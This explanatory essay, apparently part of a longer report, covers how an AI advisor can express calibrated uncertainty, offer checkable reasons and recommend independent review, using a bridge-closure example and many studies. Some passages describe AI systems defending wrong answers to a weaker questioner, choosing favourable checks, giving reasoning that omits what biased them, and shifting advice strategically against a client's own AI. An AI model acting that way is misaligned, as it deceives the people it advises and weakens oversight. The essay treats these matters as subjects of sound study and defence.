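An advisor's statement of uncertainty helps the decision-maker if she is likely to be right in the cases where the advisor is likely to be wrong. If she would be right in 70% of those cases, for example, she could use her own judgment instead. Poelitz and colleagues cite a 2020 experiment by Zhang, Liao and Bellamy in which confidence scores did not improve decisions because people struggled with the same cases as the AI.

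### Decisions that a figure can improve

A calibrated figure is more useful when the official has other options besides following or rejecting the advice. Suppose again that closing a sound bridge causes a loss of 20 and leaving a cracked one open causes a loss of 180. She could also ban lorries and let cars through, with a loss of 5 if the bridge is sound and 60 if it is cracked. Her expected loss then depends on the chance of a serious crack:

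| Chance of a serious crack | Keep open | Ban lorries | Close |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 3.6 | 6.1 | 19.6 |
| 10% | 18 | 10.5 | 18 |
| 35% | 63 | 24.25 | 13 |
| 80% | 144 | 49 | 4 |

The lorry ban is the best choice when the probability is between 4% and 20%. If an advisor reported only "a possible crack", she couldn't tell which row applied. She can use the percentage without any engineering knowledge, as long as she can judge how bad each outcome would be.

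The table also shows why the percentage should describe the chance of a crack, not confidence in the recommendation. At 35%, closing is clearly the best choice, so the advisor could truthfully say it was confident in recommending closure. The official might then conclude that the girder was almost certainly cracked, when the advisor thinks it is probably sound.

A figure can also help her decide when to pay for a review. In the earlier calculation, a review was worth its cost in doubtful cases and did harm in clear ones, so she can make this choice herself if the advisor tells her which kind of case she has. ffrench-Constant and colleagues mention similar uses, such as passing a difficult question to a stronger model.

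Delay is another option, if better information will arrive before the harm does. An engineer who can come at midnight will be in time for the school buses, but not for any lorries that cross before then. Closing the bridge until the engineer arrives protects both from a collapse, which the official could not undo. If the girder turns out to be sound, she can reopen the bridge before the buses come and will have lost only a few hours. The greater the doubt, the more she gains from a choice she can reverse.

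### Learning from weather forecasters

Weather forecasters are the standard example of a profession with good calibration. In the United States, they have given the public percentage chances of rain since the 1960s. Allan Murphy and Robert Winkler compared such forecasts with the weather in the 1970s and found a close match. When the forecast was 30%, for example, it rained about 30% of the time. Glenn Brier proposed the Brier score in 1950 to check weather forecasts. Because forecasters get the best expected score by reporting the probabilities they believe, it can also serve as a reward in training an advisor.

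Weather forecasters have unusually good conditions for learning. They make the same kind of forecast every day and soon find out whether it rained, and the forecast has no effect on the rain. A bridge advisor has none of these advantages, because serious cracks are rare, someone has to pay for an inspection to confirm them, and closing the bridge keeps away the traffic that would have tested it.

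Serving many towns would give the advisor more feedback. If engineers inspect 50 bridges that the advisor gave an 80% chance of being cracked, chance alone can move the share found cracked by about 11 percentage points in either direction. A town with two such alarms a year would need 25 years to reach even 50 inspections, while an advisor serving 100 such towns could reach that number in three months. Engineers would also have to inspect some bridges that the advisor gave a low chance, to check whether about 5% of those rated at 5% are cracked.

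The public has sometimes misunderstood even good forecasts. When Gigerenzer and colleagues (2005) asked people in five cities what a 30% chance of rain meant, many thought it would rain over 30% of the area or for 30% of the day. The official could take "80% risk" to mean the chance that the bridge will fall tomorrow, when the advisor meant the chance that the girder is cracked. Forecasters' methods for tracking accuracy are hard to apply to bridges, but an advisor can easily say which event its probability refers to.

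### Writing a useful statement

The commonest statement of uncertainty is a blanket disclaimer. For the bridge, it might read:

"This assessment was generated by AI and may contain errors. Please consult a qualified engineer before making any decision."

Both sentences are true, but the official would see them on every bridge report, even when the advisor is almost certain, so they don't help her decide what to do tonight. Villavicencio and colleagues note that such warnings are everywhere and that people still accept wrong answers. They also cite a 2024 study by Metzger and colleagues in which disclaimers about a system's limits did reduce excessive trust. But if a disclaimer lowers trust equally in every case, it makes people reject good advice along with bad.

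A more useful statement begins with the probability of a named event. If the advisor cannot justify a single figure, it is reasonable to give a range, which the official can compare with the probabilities at which her best choice changes. With the losses above, she should close the bridge at any probability from 60% to 90%, so narrowing that range would not help her. A range from 5% to 30% includes some probabilities at which a lorry ban is better and others at which closure is, so more information could be worth having.

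The advisor should then say why it is unsure, since two equally large doubts can call for different responses. Yona and colleagues distinguish a model that doesn't know a fact from one that doesn't understand what the user meant. If the advisor is unsure because a sensor may be loose, someone can check it. If it is unsure because it has never analysed a bridge of this design, the official needs an engineer who knows such bridges.

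An advisor's stated uncertainty may not reflect every source of doubt. When Poelitz and colleagues added similar-looking pieces to the puzzle, the models' errors rose from 19% to 50%, but their stated uncertainty barely changed. They often switched to a lookalike with almost the same confidence. A bridge advisor could mistake a loose sensor for a crack in the same way. Its maker could list the faults known to resemble cracks and have the advisor mention them even when its stated confidence is high. Asking the advisor the same question again would not expose such a mistake, because it might misread the sensor the same way every time.

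The advisor should also state what would change its answer, and by how much. Suppose it puts the chance of a crack at 80%, and would lower this to 15% if an inspection found the sensor loose or raise it to 90% if the sensor was firm. These figures are consistent if it thinks there is about a 13% chance that the sensor is loose, because 0.13 × 15% + 0.87 × 90% is about 80%. If the estimate would rise whatever the inspection found, even an official who knew no engineering could tell that something was wrong with the figures.

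Finally, the advisor should explain what the doubt means for the decision. It should keep the whole statement short, since extra length can raise trust without giving the official a better reason for it. Using the losses that she has given, it might tell her:

"I recommend closing the bridge tonight. There is about an 80% chance that the third girder has a serious crack, but I can't estimate the chance that the bridge will fall tomorrow. My main doubt is the sensor, because a loose one would give similar readings. If it turns out to be loose, the chance of a crack falls to about 15%, and banning lorries would be better than closing the bridge. If it is firm, the chance rises to about 90%. You can reopen the bridge if an engineer finds that the girder is sound. Engineers have checked 60 of my earlier alarms at this level, and 47 were real."

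If no such record exists, the last sentence should be "Nobody has checked how often my 80% alarms are right."

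## Giving reasons the person can check

The advisor named a loose sensor as its main doubt, which the official could inspect. Explanations often give only the reasons an answer is supposed to be right, and someone who cannot judge the answer may be no better at judging those reasons.

### Explanations that persuade without helping

An explanation can make people follow advice more often without helping them find its errors. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Kozuch Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 320 people, who predicted either whether a student would pass a course or whether an adult earned more than a certain amount. Every participant saw a table of facts about the person, such as weekly study time or marital status, and a prediction from GPT-4o, which was right about 70% of the time. Three quarters of them also read an explanation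 that the researchers had told GPT-4o to write neutrally, persuasively or extremely persuasively.

No type of explanation made participants more accurate. They followed the prediction more often when it came with a neutral explanation than when it came alone. The mildly persuasive version had a similar effect, but it was not statistically significant. Much of the increase came from cases where the prediction was wrong. Extremely persuasive explanations seem to have put some people off, since participants followed these less often than the milder ones and took longer to decide. Participants learned after each case whether they had been right. The official gets no such feedback, so she would be even less likely to notice that a fluent explanation came with a wrong answer.

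In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) showed participants an AI's answer and then its explanation, to separate the effects of the two. The 27 participants tried up to 16 visual puzzles, each a pattern with one panel missing. They chose a panel on their own, again after seeing the AI's answer, and a third time after seeing its explanation. The explanation was either a written argument or a heatmap, which marks the parts of the image that influenced the answer.

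| When participants chose | Accuracy | Confidence (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Before any help | 37.0% | 3.66 |
| After the AI's answer | 49.8% | 3.61 |
| After its explanation | 48.8% | 3.81 |

People were more accurate when they were given the answer, and adding an explanation only made them more confident. In a follow-up with 100 people and similar puzzles, written explanations again brought no significant improvement over the answer alone.

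Explanations did help in a third experiment, in which 80 people answered ten questions from the LSAT, the American law-school entrance test. ChatGPT-5 suggested an answer to each question, and six were right. People who saw only these answers scored 48.5%. Those who also read the model's explanations scored 72.5%, above the 60% they would have scored by copying every answer. When the suggestion was wrong, people with explanations found the right answer 47.5% of the time, compared with 27.5% for those without.

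One possible reason is that a reader can compare an argument about an LSAT passage with the passage itself, sentence by sentence. It may be harder to match a paragraph about shapes to a picture. Cohen and colleagues did not test this, and an older model wrote the explanations for the visual puzzles, so the difference may have another cause. Each LSAT group also had only 20 people.

### Showing the evidence

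An advisor can also let the person see the evidence it used. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) gave 208 people eight claims from fact-checking websites, such as that a windmill never generates as much energy as it took to build. An AI system judged each claim true or false and stated how certain it was, and half of its verdicts were wrong. Participants could open the two documents behind each verdict, and then chose whether to use the verdict or ask for more research. A third of the participants read an explanation of the verdict, another third read an explanation of the system's uncertainty, and the rest read neither.

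Participants used 73% of the correct verdicts and 36% of the wrong ones, with no significant difference between the groups. They reported relying on the documents in 68% of decisions, more than on any other source. Explanations seem to have replaced some of this reading. Among people who got no explanation, 83% opened every document, compared with 55% and 57% in the two groups that got one.

Having the documents in the same window probably helped. Nearly two thirds of participants opened both documents for every claim, whereas Warren and colleagues cite earlier studies in which only 10–28% of people clicked on links to sources. If the advisor has a photograph of the girder, it should put the photograph in its message instead of citing a page of a report.

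Everyone in the experiment could open the documents, so we can't tell how much worse people would have done without them. To reject a wrong verdict, participants only had to ask for more research, which is easier than finding the right answer. Evidence can also persuade people for bad reasons. The researchers had removed the names of the sources, and some participants took statistics as a sign that a document was reliable. The official might likewise trust "60 microstrain" more than "a large rise", even though she can't check either.

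### Making the answer easier to verify

According to *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, Raymond Fok and Daniel Weld's *In Search of Verifiability* (2024) argues that AI assistance improves people's decisions only when it makes the AI's recommendation easier to verify. Their argument offers a reason why explanations so often fail, and it fits the experiments above. A student's study time and family background don't settle whether he passed, so an explanation that rearranged those facts gave Marusich and colleagues' participants no way to check the AI's recommendation.

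A reason is useful to the official if she has a fair chance of finding it false when the recommendation is wrong. If the advisor tells her that repeated loading causes fatigue cracks and that the third girder carries most of the lorries, both statements could be true of a sound bridge, so confirming them would not help her find out whether this one is cracked. If the advisor tells her that the sensor is firmly attached, she can look, and she might find that it isn't.

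Many models write out their reasoning, but the text the official reads may not describe what produced the answer. The same paper cites a 2023 study by Turpin and colleagues, which found that written reasoning can leave out factors that biased a model's answer. For example, if the official begins by writing that she is sure the bridge is beyond repair, the advisor might agree for that reason but then write an explanation about metal fatigue that doesn't mention her opinion.

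A reason the person can check does not depend on the advisor correctly describing how it reached its recommendation. For example, if the sensor is hanging off the girder, its readings are suspect regardless of what led the advisor to mention it.

### Random checks

The paper builds on interactive proofs, an idea from computer science in which a powerful prover argues for a claim and a weaker verifier tests the argument before accepting it. In the paper's version, the prover is an AI system and the verifier is a person, and either can make mistakes.

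Its main example is a conference schedule that an AI system presents as free of conflicts. The organiser could ask whether a speaker named Lee can attend both of her sessions. If her panel starts at 10:15, during her keynote, the organiser knows the claim is false without reading the rest of the schedule. One failed check is enough to reject the claim, but accepting it takes more. A passed check counts as evidence only if a false claim would have had a known chance of failing, no matter what the AI system said.

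Checking requirements at random can give the organiser a chance of finding an error. She first writes a complete list of requirements, for instance that no two sessions with the same speaker overlap. She then draws requirements at random and checks each against the original records. If at least one of *J* requirements is broken, each draw has at least a 1 in *J* chance of finding a broken one, however persuasive the AI system is.

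The official could use the same method on a plan for the weeks when the bridge is closed. Suppose the advisor reroutes every bus, bin lorry and home-care visit, and the plan has to meet 1,000 requirements. One is that the number 14 bus fits under the railway arch on its new route, which she can check from the height of the bus and the sign on the arch. If the plan breaks *k* of the requirements and she makes *n* random checks, each drawn from the full list,

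chance of catching the plan = 1 − (1 − *k*/1,000)ⁿ

With 59 checks, the results are:

| Requirements the plan breaks | Chance that 59 checks find one |
|---|---|
| 50 | 95% |
| 10 | 45% |
| 1 | 6% |

Random checks are therefore likely to expose a careless plan but can easily miss a single mistake. She would have to check 950 requirements to have a 95% chance of finding the one that is broken. If that mistake is a bus too tall for the arch, a 6% chance of finding it is far too low. She should check every requirement that could get someone killed if it were broken, and a random sample of the rest.

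The advisor must not choose which requirements the official checks, because it could pick 59 that it knew were met. The paper describes experiments from 2023 in which people questioned a single consultant who argued for an answer, and made many of their errors because the consultant obscured the relevant evidence. The official can still follow up anything that looks suspicious, as long as she decides beforehand how often she will draw at random instead. The guarantee then depends only on the random draws.

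### The cost of another check

More checks also make her more likely to reject a sound plan by mistake. If she misreads 1% of the met requirements as unmet, and rejects the plan at the first apparent failure, she has a 45% chance of rejecting a perfect plan with 59 checks and a 69% chance with 118. Rechecking each apparent failure would reduce the 45% to less than 1%, if misreading a requirement once doesn't make her more likely to misread it again.

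The paper gives bounds for both kinds of mistake. Let *q* be the highest chance that a false claim passes a check done correctly, *c* the lowest chance that the person does a check correctly, and *a* the lowest chance that an honest AI system supplies what the check needs. If these are the same for every check, and she accepts the claim only after *n* passes in a row, then

chance of accepting a false claim ≤ (1 − *c*(1 − *q*))ⁿ

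chance of accepting a true claim ≥ (*ac*)ⁿ

The first bound holds even if the AI system is trying to deceive her and adapts its answers to her questions. The second needs the system to be honest. For checks that catch a false claim half the time, with *a* and *c* both 99%, the bounds are:

| Number of checks | False claims accepted, at most | True claims accepted, at least |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6.5% | 92.3% |
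| 5 | 3.3% | 90.4% |
| 6 | 1.7% | 88.6% |

If she wants to accept at most 5% of false claims and at least 90% of true ones, these bounds guarantee both only with exactly five checks. With weaker checks, there may be no number that works. For a schedule with 100 requirements and a person who does 90% of checks correctly, she would need 332 passed checks to reach the 5% target, according to the paper. Almost no sound schedule would pass them all.

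Small checks are still worthwhile if people do them much more reliably than one large check, but nobody has yet measured whether they do. The paper's figures for human reliability are assumptions, and its simulations used one AI model to defend answers and another to question it, with no human participants. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered 198 difficult science questions and the smaller Haiku 4.5 questioned it, the answers Haiku accepted unchanged were right 93.5% of the time, compared with 51.1% for the rest. On a harder set of questions, Haiku accepted 32% of the wrong first answers unchanged but only 25% of the right ones.

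The researchers also told Sonnet to defend wrong answers to the easier set, and Haiku accepted 6% of them, or 9% when they told Sonnet to be strategic. In all these simulations, Haiku chose its own questions instead of using the random checks that the bounds require. The results suggest that questioning stops working when the questioner knows too little about the subject, so it may not help an official who knows nothing about steel.

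### Answers that come with a proof

Some programs, called certifying algorithms, make random checks unnecessary by supplying a certificate with each answer, like the one that shows a number is prime. Suppose the official wants to know whether a 40-tonne lorry can reach the quarry across the river while the bridge is closed. If it can, the program gives her the route, and she can look up the weight limits along it.

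If the program can't find a route, an ordinary one would report only that, and she could not tell whether it had looked everywhere. A certifying program would also list every other crossing of the river with its weight limit. She can check on a map whether the list is complete. If it is, and every limit is below 40 tonnes, she knows that no route exists without having to understand how the program searched. But her map could be out of date, and she could not tell that from the list.

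Other answers need no certificate because they can be tested quickly. Engineering software often multiplies matrices, which are tables of numbers. Multiplying two 1,000-by-1,000 matrices in the ordinary way takes a billion multiplications. In 1977, Rūsiņš Freivalds published a much faster way to check a claimed product. To test whether *AB* = *C*, a program picks a random column *r* of zeros and ones, then compares *A*(*Br*) with *Cr*. This takes about three million multiplications.

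A small example shows why the test works. Let *A* have the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and let *B* have the rows (2, 0) and (1, 5). Their product has the rows (4, 10) and (10, 20), but suppose the advisor's answer, *C*, has 21 as its last number. If *r* is (1, 1), then *A*(*Br*) is (14, 30) and *Cr* is (14, 31), so the test finds the error. If *r* is (1, 0), both are (4, 10), and the test misses it. Because the wrong number is in the second column, the test finds it whenever the second entry of *r* is 1, which is half the time. For any wrong product, each test has at least a 50% chance of finding an error, so the chance that ten tests all miss it is less than 1 in 1,000.

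### Proofs that a computer checks

A proof assistant is a program that checks mathematical proofs. Someone first has to write the proof in a formal language, such as Lean, in steps basic enough for a computer to verify each one mechanically (Quanta Magazine, *Transformation*). *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) describes the check as exhaustive, down to the foundations of mathematics and the fundamental rules of logic.

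In October 2026, OpenAI's models used Lean for a proof of the local smoothing conjecture, which Christopher Sogge proposed in 1991. The conjecture concerns how sharply waves can focus. A wave may focus intensely for a very short time, but at a typical moment it focuses much less. *OpenAI 宣布斩获三项重大科学突破，涉及数学猜想、计算机算法及千禧年难题* (杨, 2026) reports that OpenAI had the proof on October 18 and finished the Lean version the next day. The proof covers every dimension and also settles the Kakeya conjecture, another well-known problem in the same field.

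Lean checks that every step follows from the definitions, the axioms and the steps before it, so mathematicians don't need to follow the argument to know that the final statement is true. They still have to check that the statement and the definitions it uses match the conjecture. Lean can't do this because it has no access to what Sogge meant by it.

Checking the statement is usually much less work than checking the proof. According to Quanta Magazine, Anthropic's AI agents wrote about 13 million lines of code to prove Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean. The theorem fits on one line: if *n* is a whole number greater than 2, no positive whole numbers satisfy *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ = *c*ⁿ. Checking the statement of the local smoothing conjecture takes more care, since a reader also has to check how the code defines a wave and measures its size.

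People can easily assume that a formal proof covers more than it does. On October 6, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, many of them with Lean code. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning Lean, warns readers to test AI-written code before relying on it. According to a passage from the post quoted by theHigherGeometer (2026), about 38 of the 290 theorems that came with Lean code had code that did not even state the paper's main theorem. In one paper, OpenAI claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but the main theorem in the code is only a corollary from the paper. OpenAI had not presented the code as a proof of the main result, but a reader who saw only that the paper came with Lean code could have assumed it was.

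A formal proof can also differ from the written proof it accompanies. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, found that the Lean proof for OpenAI's result on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, does not correspond to the written one. The Lean proof still establishes the theorem if the formal statement is right, but people who want to learn from the written argument have to check it separately.

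Even with these limits, computer checking finds errors that people miss. A sign error has led to the retraction of three of OpenAI's 722 papers, none of which had Lean code. Quanta Magazine reports that the startup Axiom Math found 96 minor errors in 47 published papers while translating a famous result about finite groups into Lean. Lean itself has had a soundness bug, which can let a checker accept an invalid proof, but such bugs are much rarer than mistakes in ordinary proofs.

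Someone who cannot read Lean must still trust other people when accepting such a proof. In Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026), Benjamin Friedman, a postdoctoral fellow in Montreal, writes that he believes results verified in Lean but that this is "basically an appeal to authority". The official would have to trust whoever confirmed that the formal statement was the right one. A proof assistant could check a calculation that a girder of a given thickness and type of steel can carry 40 tonnes, but someone would still have to measure the girder on her bridge.

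### When people check one step each

If one person cannot check a long argument, several people could each check one step. Researchers call this factored evaluation. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* describes experiments by Saunders and colleagues (2020) in which each judge saw only one step of an argument. The judges flagged some invalid arguments, but their judgments of individual steps varied widely, and the combined verdict was unreliable.

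Small error rates add up quickly in this arrangement. If ten judges each check one step of a sound argument, and each wrongly rejects a sound step 10% of the time, all ten will approve the argument only 35% of the time. Allowing one objection would approve more sound arguments, but it would also let through any argument with a single flaw that only one judge noticed.

Checking each step separately can also miss errors in how the steps fit together. One judge might confirm that the strain in the third girder has risen by 60 microstrain, while another confirms that such a rise overnight would suggest a crack. If the strain took three months to rise, the argument is wrong even though both judges are right. The conference schedule can be checked one requirement at a time, because a schedule that meets every requirement on a complete list has no conflicts. Nobody can write such a list for most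 arguments in ordinary language, so someone has to read the whole argument as well as its parts.

### Three checks for the official

The advisor should choose checks on the bridge that the official can carry out tonight and that could change her decision. Developers can train a model to write answers that people find easier to check, but the model still has to choose checks that suit this official and this bridge.

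A check can be easy and still be useless. Suppose there is a rust-stained line on the third girder, and such lines appear on 90% of cracked girders and 80% of sound ones. If she finds the line, the chance of a serious crack rises from 80% to about 82%. If she doesn't, it falls to about 67%. With the losses she gave earlier, closing the bridge is the best choice either way, so she would have gone out with a torch for nothing. The advisor might write this instead:

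"I recommend closing the bridge now, then making three checks. Stay on the riverside path and do not go under the deck.

1. Shine a torch at the grey box near the north end of the third girder. This is the sensor, and it should lie flat against the steel. If one end hangs away, the chance of a serious crack falls from 80% to about 15%, and you could reopen the bridge to cars but not to lorries. If it lies flat, it could still be loose, so my estimate would barely change.

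2. Open today's readings and pick any five lorries. In each row, the number for girder 3 should be at least twice the number for girder 2. In last month's file, the two numbers should be about equal. If you find anything else, I have misread the data, and you should disregard my 80%.

3. Look in the town's maintenance log, which I can't see. If anyone has moved or replaced that sensor since last month, the change in the readings may come from the new fitting. The chance of a crack would again be about 15%.

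"You can't learn from these checks whether readings like these mean the girder is cracked. You need an engineer for that, even if all three checks support my recommendation."

The official picks the lorries in the second check so that the advisor cannot choose rows that suit it. If its description is wrong for half of the rows, five random picks have a 97% chance of including at least one error. If it is wrong for only one row in ten, the chance is 41%, so she should pick more rows if she has time. She doesn't need to know what strain is, since she only has to compare two numbers.

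The third check uses evidence that the advisor lacks. The advisor may have reasoned correctly from the readings and still be wrong because a contractor refitted the sensor on Tuesday. The person could learn about the refit from the log, but not from any explanation of the advisor's reasoning.

The advisor mentions the engineer at the end because three successful checks might make the official feel she has finished checking, as the diagram of arguments may have done in Villavicencio and colleagues' experiment. She can confirm that the sensor looks firm, the numbers are as described and nobody has touched the equipment, but she still has to take the advisor's word that the numbers point to a crack.

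## Recommending an independent review

An engineer could judge for the official whether the readings point to a crack. But a review is worth commissioning only if it catches enough of the advisor's errors, and a reviewer who makes the same errors will approve them.

### What makes a review independent

A reviewer is more likely to catch the advisor's errors if she has different information from the advisor's. An engineer who inspects the steel can discover that the sensor is loose, which she could not learn from the readings alone. But she can still miss an error if she and the advisor both rely on drawings that show the wrong grade of steel.

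Using a different method also helps, because an ultrasound test of the girder doesn't depend on how anyone interprets strain. But methods can differ less than they appear to. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with another kind of AI judge and found that the two tended to make errors in the same places.

The reviewer's incentives also matter. The company that sold the sensors may not want to find a faulty one, and a contractor who hopes to repair the girder may be too ready to find a crack. A reviewer from outside both companies can still share the advisor's bias if people would blame the reviewer and the advisor for a collapse but not for a needless closure.

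A company may have a reason to keep its AI advisor from recommending independent review, since a review that exposes the advisor's errors could lose the company business. In *Asymmetric Trust Effects of Corrective AI in Expert Advisory Workflows* (Kim, Daneshi and colleagues, 2026), 157 people planned a university timetable with a simulated human advisor. When the advisor made a mistake, they trusted the advisor less and were less willing to return, even though every final timetable was correct.

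Finally, the reviewer should reach a view before seeing the advisor's. This is hard to arrange if the official calls an engineer about a bridge she has just closed, because the engineer can guess that the advisor recommended closing it.

### Programs that failed together

Software engineers have tested whether people who work separately make different mistakes. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program without consulting each other, and a computer runs every version and takes the majority's answer. If each version fails on one input in 1,000, and the failures are independent, a given pair of versions will both fail on one input in a million.

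In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, Knight and Leveson (1986) asked 27 students at two universities to each write a program that used radar data to decide whether to launch a missile interceptor. Each program had to pass 200 tests before the researchers ran it on a million more. Six programs never failed, and 23 of the 27 were right more than 99.9% of the time.

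However, two or more programs failed on the same input in 1,255 tests. If the failures had been independent, this would have happened about 126 times, given each program's failure rate. On two of the inputs, eight programs failed. Four students had compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases because computers round numbers. Programs from both universities shared faults, so having different teachers had not prevented them. Similarly, two engineers from different firms might both overlook an unusual kind of crack.

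Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the experiment with AI systems as the programmers (*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, 2026). They tested 48 programs, written in three languages by various models. Two or more programs failed together on 429 of a million inputs, compared with about 115 expected by chance. A common mistake was to use the circle that passes through three points when the task required the smallest circle that contains them. The two circles differ if the points form a triangle with an angle above 90 degrees.

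Voting still reduced the average number of failures, from 387 for a single program to 131 for a majority of three. Much of this gain came from outvoting a few bad programs, one of which failed 10,469 times. The worst groups of three still failed on 419 inputs, because a majority vote cannot remove an error that most of the programs share.

Disagreement between two assessments can be useful even without a vote. Knight and Leveson describe a Swedish railway system in which two programs controlled the signals, which turned red if the programs gave different results. The official could likewise keep the bridge closed while two assessments conflict, which protects her from an error that only one of them makes.

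For important software, organisations also use independent verification and validation. Verification checks that a system meets its specification, and validation checks that it does what its users need. The engineering standard IEEE 1012 distinguishes three kinds of independence: technical (the reviewers form their own understanding of the problem), managerial (they answer to different managers than the developers do) and financial (the developers do not control their budget). A state engineer who interpreted the readings with the advisor's own software would have managerial and financial independence but not technical independence.

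None of these arrangements proves that two parties will fail independently. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot establish such independence for software that must almost never fail. Likewise, a handful of bridges is too few for the official to learn how often an engineer and the advisor would both miss a crack.

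### Second readers of mammograms

Medicine has better measurements, because many screening programmes have two people examine every mammogram, and biopsies later show who was right. *Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading* covered 99,013 mammograms, and the second reader didn't know the first reader's decision. The first reader's recalls led to 616 cancer diagnoses. The second reader recalled another 612 women, 82 of whom had cancer. The programme therefore called back six or seven women without cancer for each extra cancer it found.

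Posso, Carles and colleagues (2016), in *Cost-Effectiveness of Double Reading versus Single Reading of Mammograms*, calculated the cost of a second reader in Barcelona. Among 28,636 mammograms, double reading found 148 cancers, compared with 137 for the first reader alone. It cost an extra €183,523, or about €16,700 for each additional cancer, compared with an average of about €8,300 per cancer with one reader. They concluded that double reading did not appear cost-effective. But whether the additional cancers were worth the cost of finding them depends on how much each woman gained from earlier treatment, which the study did not measure. The difference of 11 cancers could also be due to chance.

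Seeing the first reviewer's decision can change the second reviewer's. Cooper, Jenkinson and colleagues (2021), in *Optimising breast cancer screening reading*, analysed 1.1 million women's screenings at 43 English centres, some of which hid the first reader's decision from the second. When the first reader wanted to recall a woman at her first screening, the second agreed about 75% of the time if the decision was visible and 70% if it was hidden. When the first reader did not want to recall her, hiding the decision made almost no difference.

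Whether the second reader sees the first reader's decision matters because a disagreement sends the mammogram to a third reader or a group, which usually doesn't happen when the two agree. Among the women recalled, 22.1% had cancer when the first decision was hidden, compared with 20.6% when it was visible. Part of this gap probably comes from differences between centres, since even the first readers, who had no earlier decision to see, recalled fewer women where the second reader was blinded. Hiding the first decision also takes some discipline because, according to *Service and clinical impacts of reader bias in breast cancer screening*, British reporting systems let second readers unblind themselves.

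### Second opinions from doctors

Patients who ask a second doctor often get a different opinion. In the studies covered by the systematic review *Patient-initiated second medical consultations*, the second doctor confirmed the diagnosis in 50–57% of cases and changed it in 13–15%. Treatment advice seems to vary more. Among patients with lung cancer, the second opinion differed on diagnosis in 9% of cases and on treatment in 37%.

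*Clinical value of second opinions in oncology* looked for changes large enough to affect the patient's health. Reviewers found 13 such changes of diagnosis in 120 cancer cases, with rates ranging from one in 30 for colorectal cancer to five in 30 for head and neck cancer. An advisor that knew such rates for bridges could recommend review more often for the designs engineers misjudge most.

These figures measure how often doctors disagreed, not how often the second opinion corrected an error. A second doctor can replace a right diagnosis with a wrong one, and most of the studies have no definitive test, such as a biopsy, to show who was right. *Outcomes of second opinions in general internal medicine* notes that people mostly ask for a second opinion when the first doctor found no explanation or the treatment isn't working. We should therefore expect more disagreement about these patients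 than about patients in general.

### Whether another AI system counts

The official could get a second opinion from another AI system within a minute, for almost nothing. That opinion is less useful the more often the two systems make the same mistakes.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, rather than the 33% expected if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even with models from other companies.

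Newer models still share errors. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 judge which of two answers was better. Each was right 91–93% of the time, but they made the same error together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have. The average correlation between their errors was 0.56, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means that they always fail together. Hossain and colleagues convert this into an equivalent number of independent judges:

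equivalent judges = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1) × correlation)

For these three models, the result is about 1.4. Weaker models with public weights made quite different errors, and adding five of them to a panel of six leading models raised the equivalent number from 1.9 to 3.8. But a reviewer who makes different mistakes is less useful if she makes many more of them. The panel of 11 was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for a majority vote of GPT, Claude and Grok alone.

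Suppose the advisor and a second AI system each judge 90% of bridges correctly. If their errors were independent, they would be right about 99% of the time when they agreed. If their errors had a correlation of 0.56, they would be right only 93% of the time when they agreed, so agreement should barely reassure the official. Disagreement is still informative because, on a yes-or-no question, one of them must be wrong.

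How often models make the same errors depends on the task, and none of the studies below tested bridges. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. A vote among 15 models was right 84% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. In *LLMs as a Jury* (2026), by contrast, four models were unanimously wrong on only six of 198 science questions and none of 530 mathematics problems. In *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026), three leading models checked whether work met a list of requirements, and on average only 16% of their errors overlapped for research reports and 21% for programming.

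*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) measured what a second model adds as a reviewer. Song planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code, documentation and scripts that Claude had written. Two reviews by Claude in fresh sessions found 43% of the errors, while one by Claude and one by GPT-5.4 together found 57%. However, the mixed pair did not find significantly more than two reviews by GPT-5.4, so the gain may have come from GPT-5.4 being a better reviewer rather than from using a different model. Song also could not verify all the records of Claude's reviews, so the evidence is weaker than the size of the gap suggests.

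An AI system can be a good second reader alongside a person. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* describes a Swedish trial, MASAI, that compared AI-supported reading with standard double reading in 105,915 women. The AI-supported programme found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under standard double reading, and cut the reading workload by 44%. HealthDay's *AI-Supported Mammography Screening Noninferior to Double Reading for Interval Cancer Rate* (2026) reports that fewer women were diagnosed with cancer between screenings, 1.55 per 1,000 compared with 1.76. The AI in this trial had a clear image to read, whereas a second AI system given the same file of readings from the bridge would still have no way to see the girder.

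### If the advisor expects a second opinion

An advisor may change its advice if it expects the official to ask another AI system. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* models an advisor that can predict the advice of its client's personal AI, but not whether she will ask for it. The client takes a weighted average of her own estimate and the advice she receives. The advisor shifts its recommendation away from the personal AI's advice to bring that average closer to the advisor's own target.

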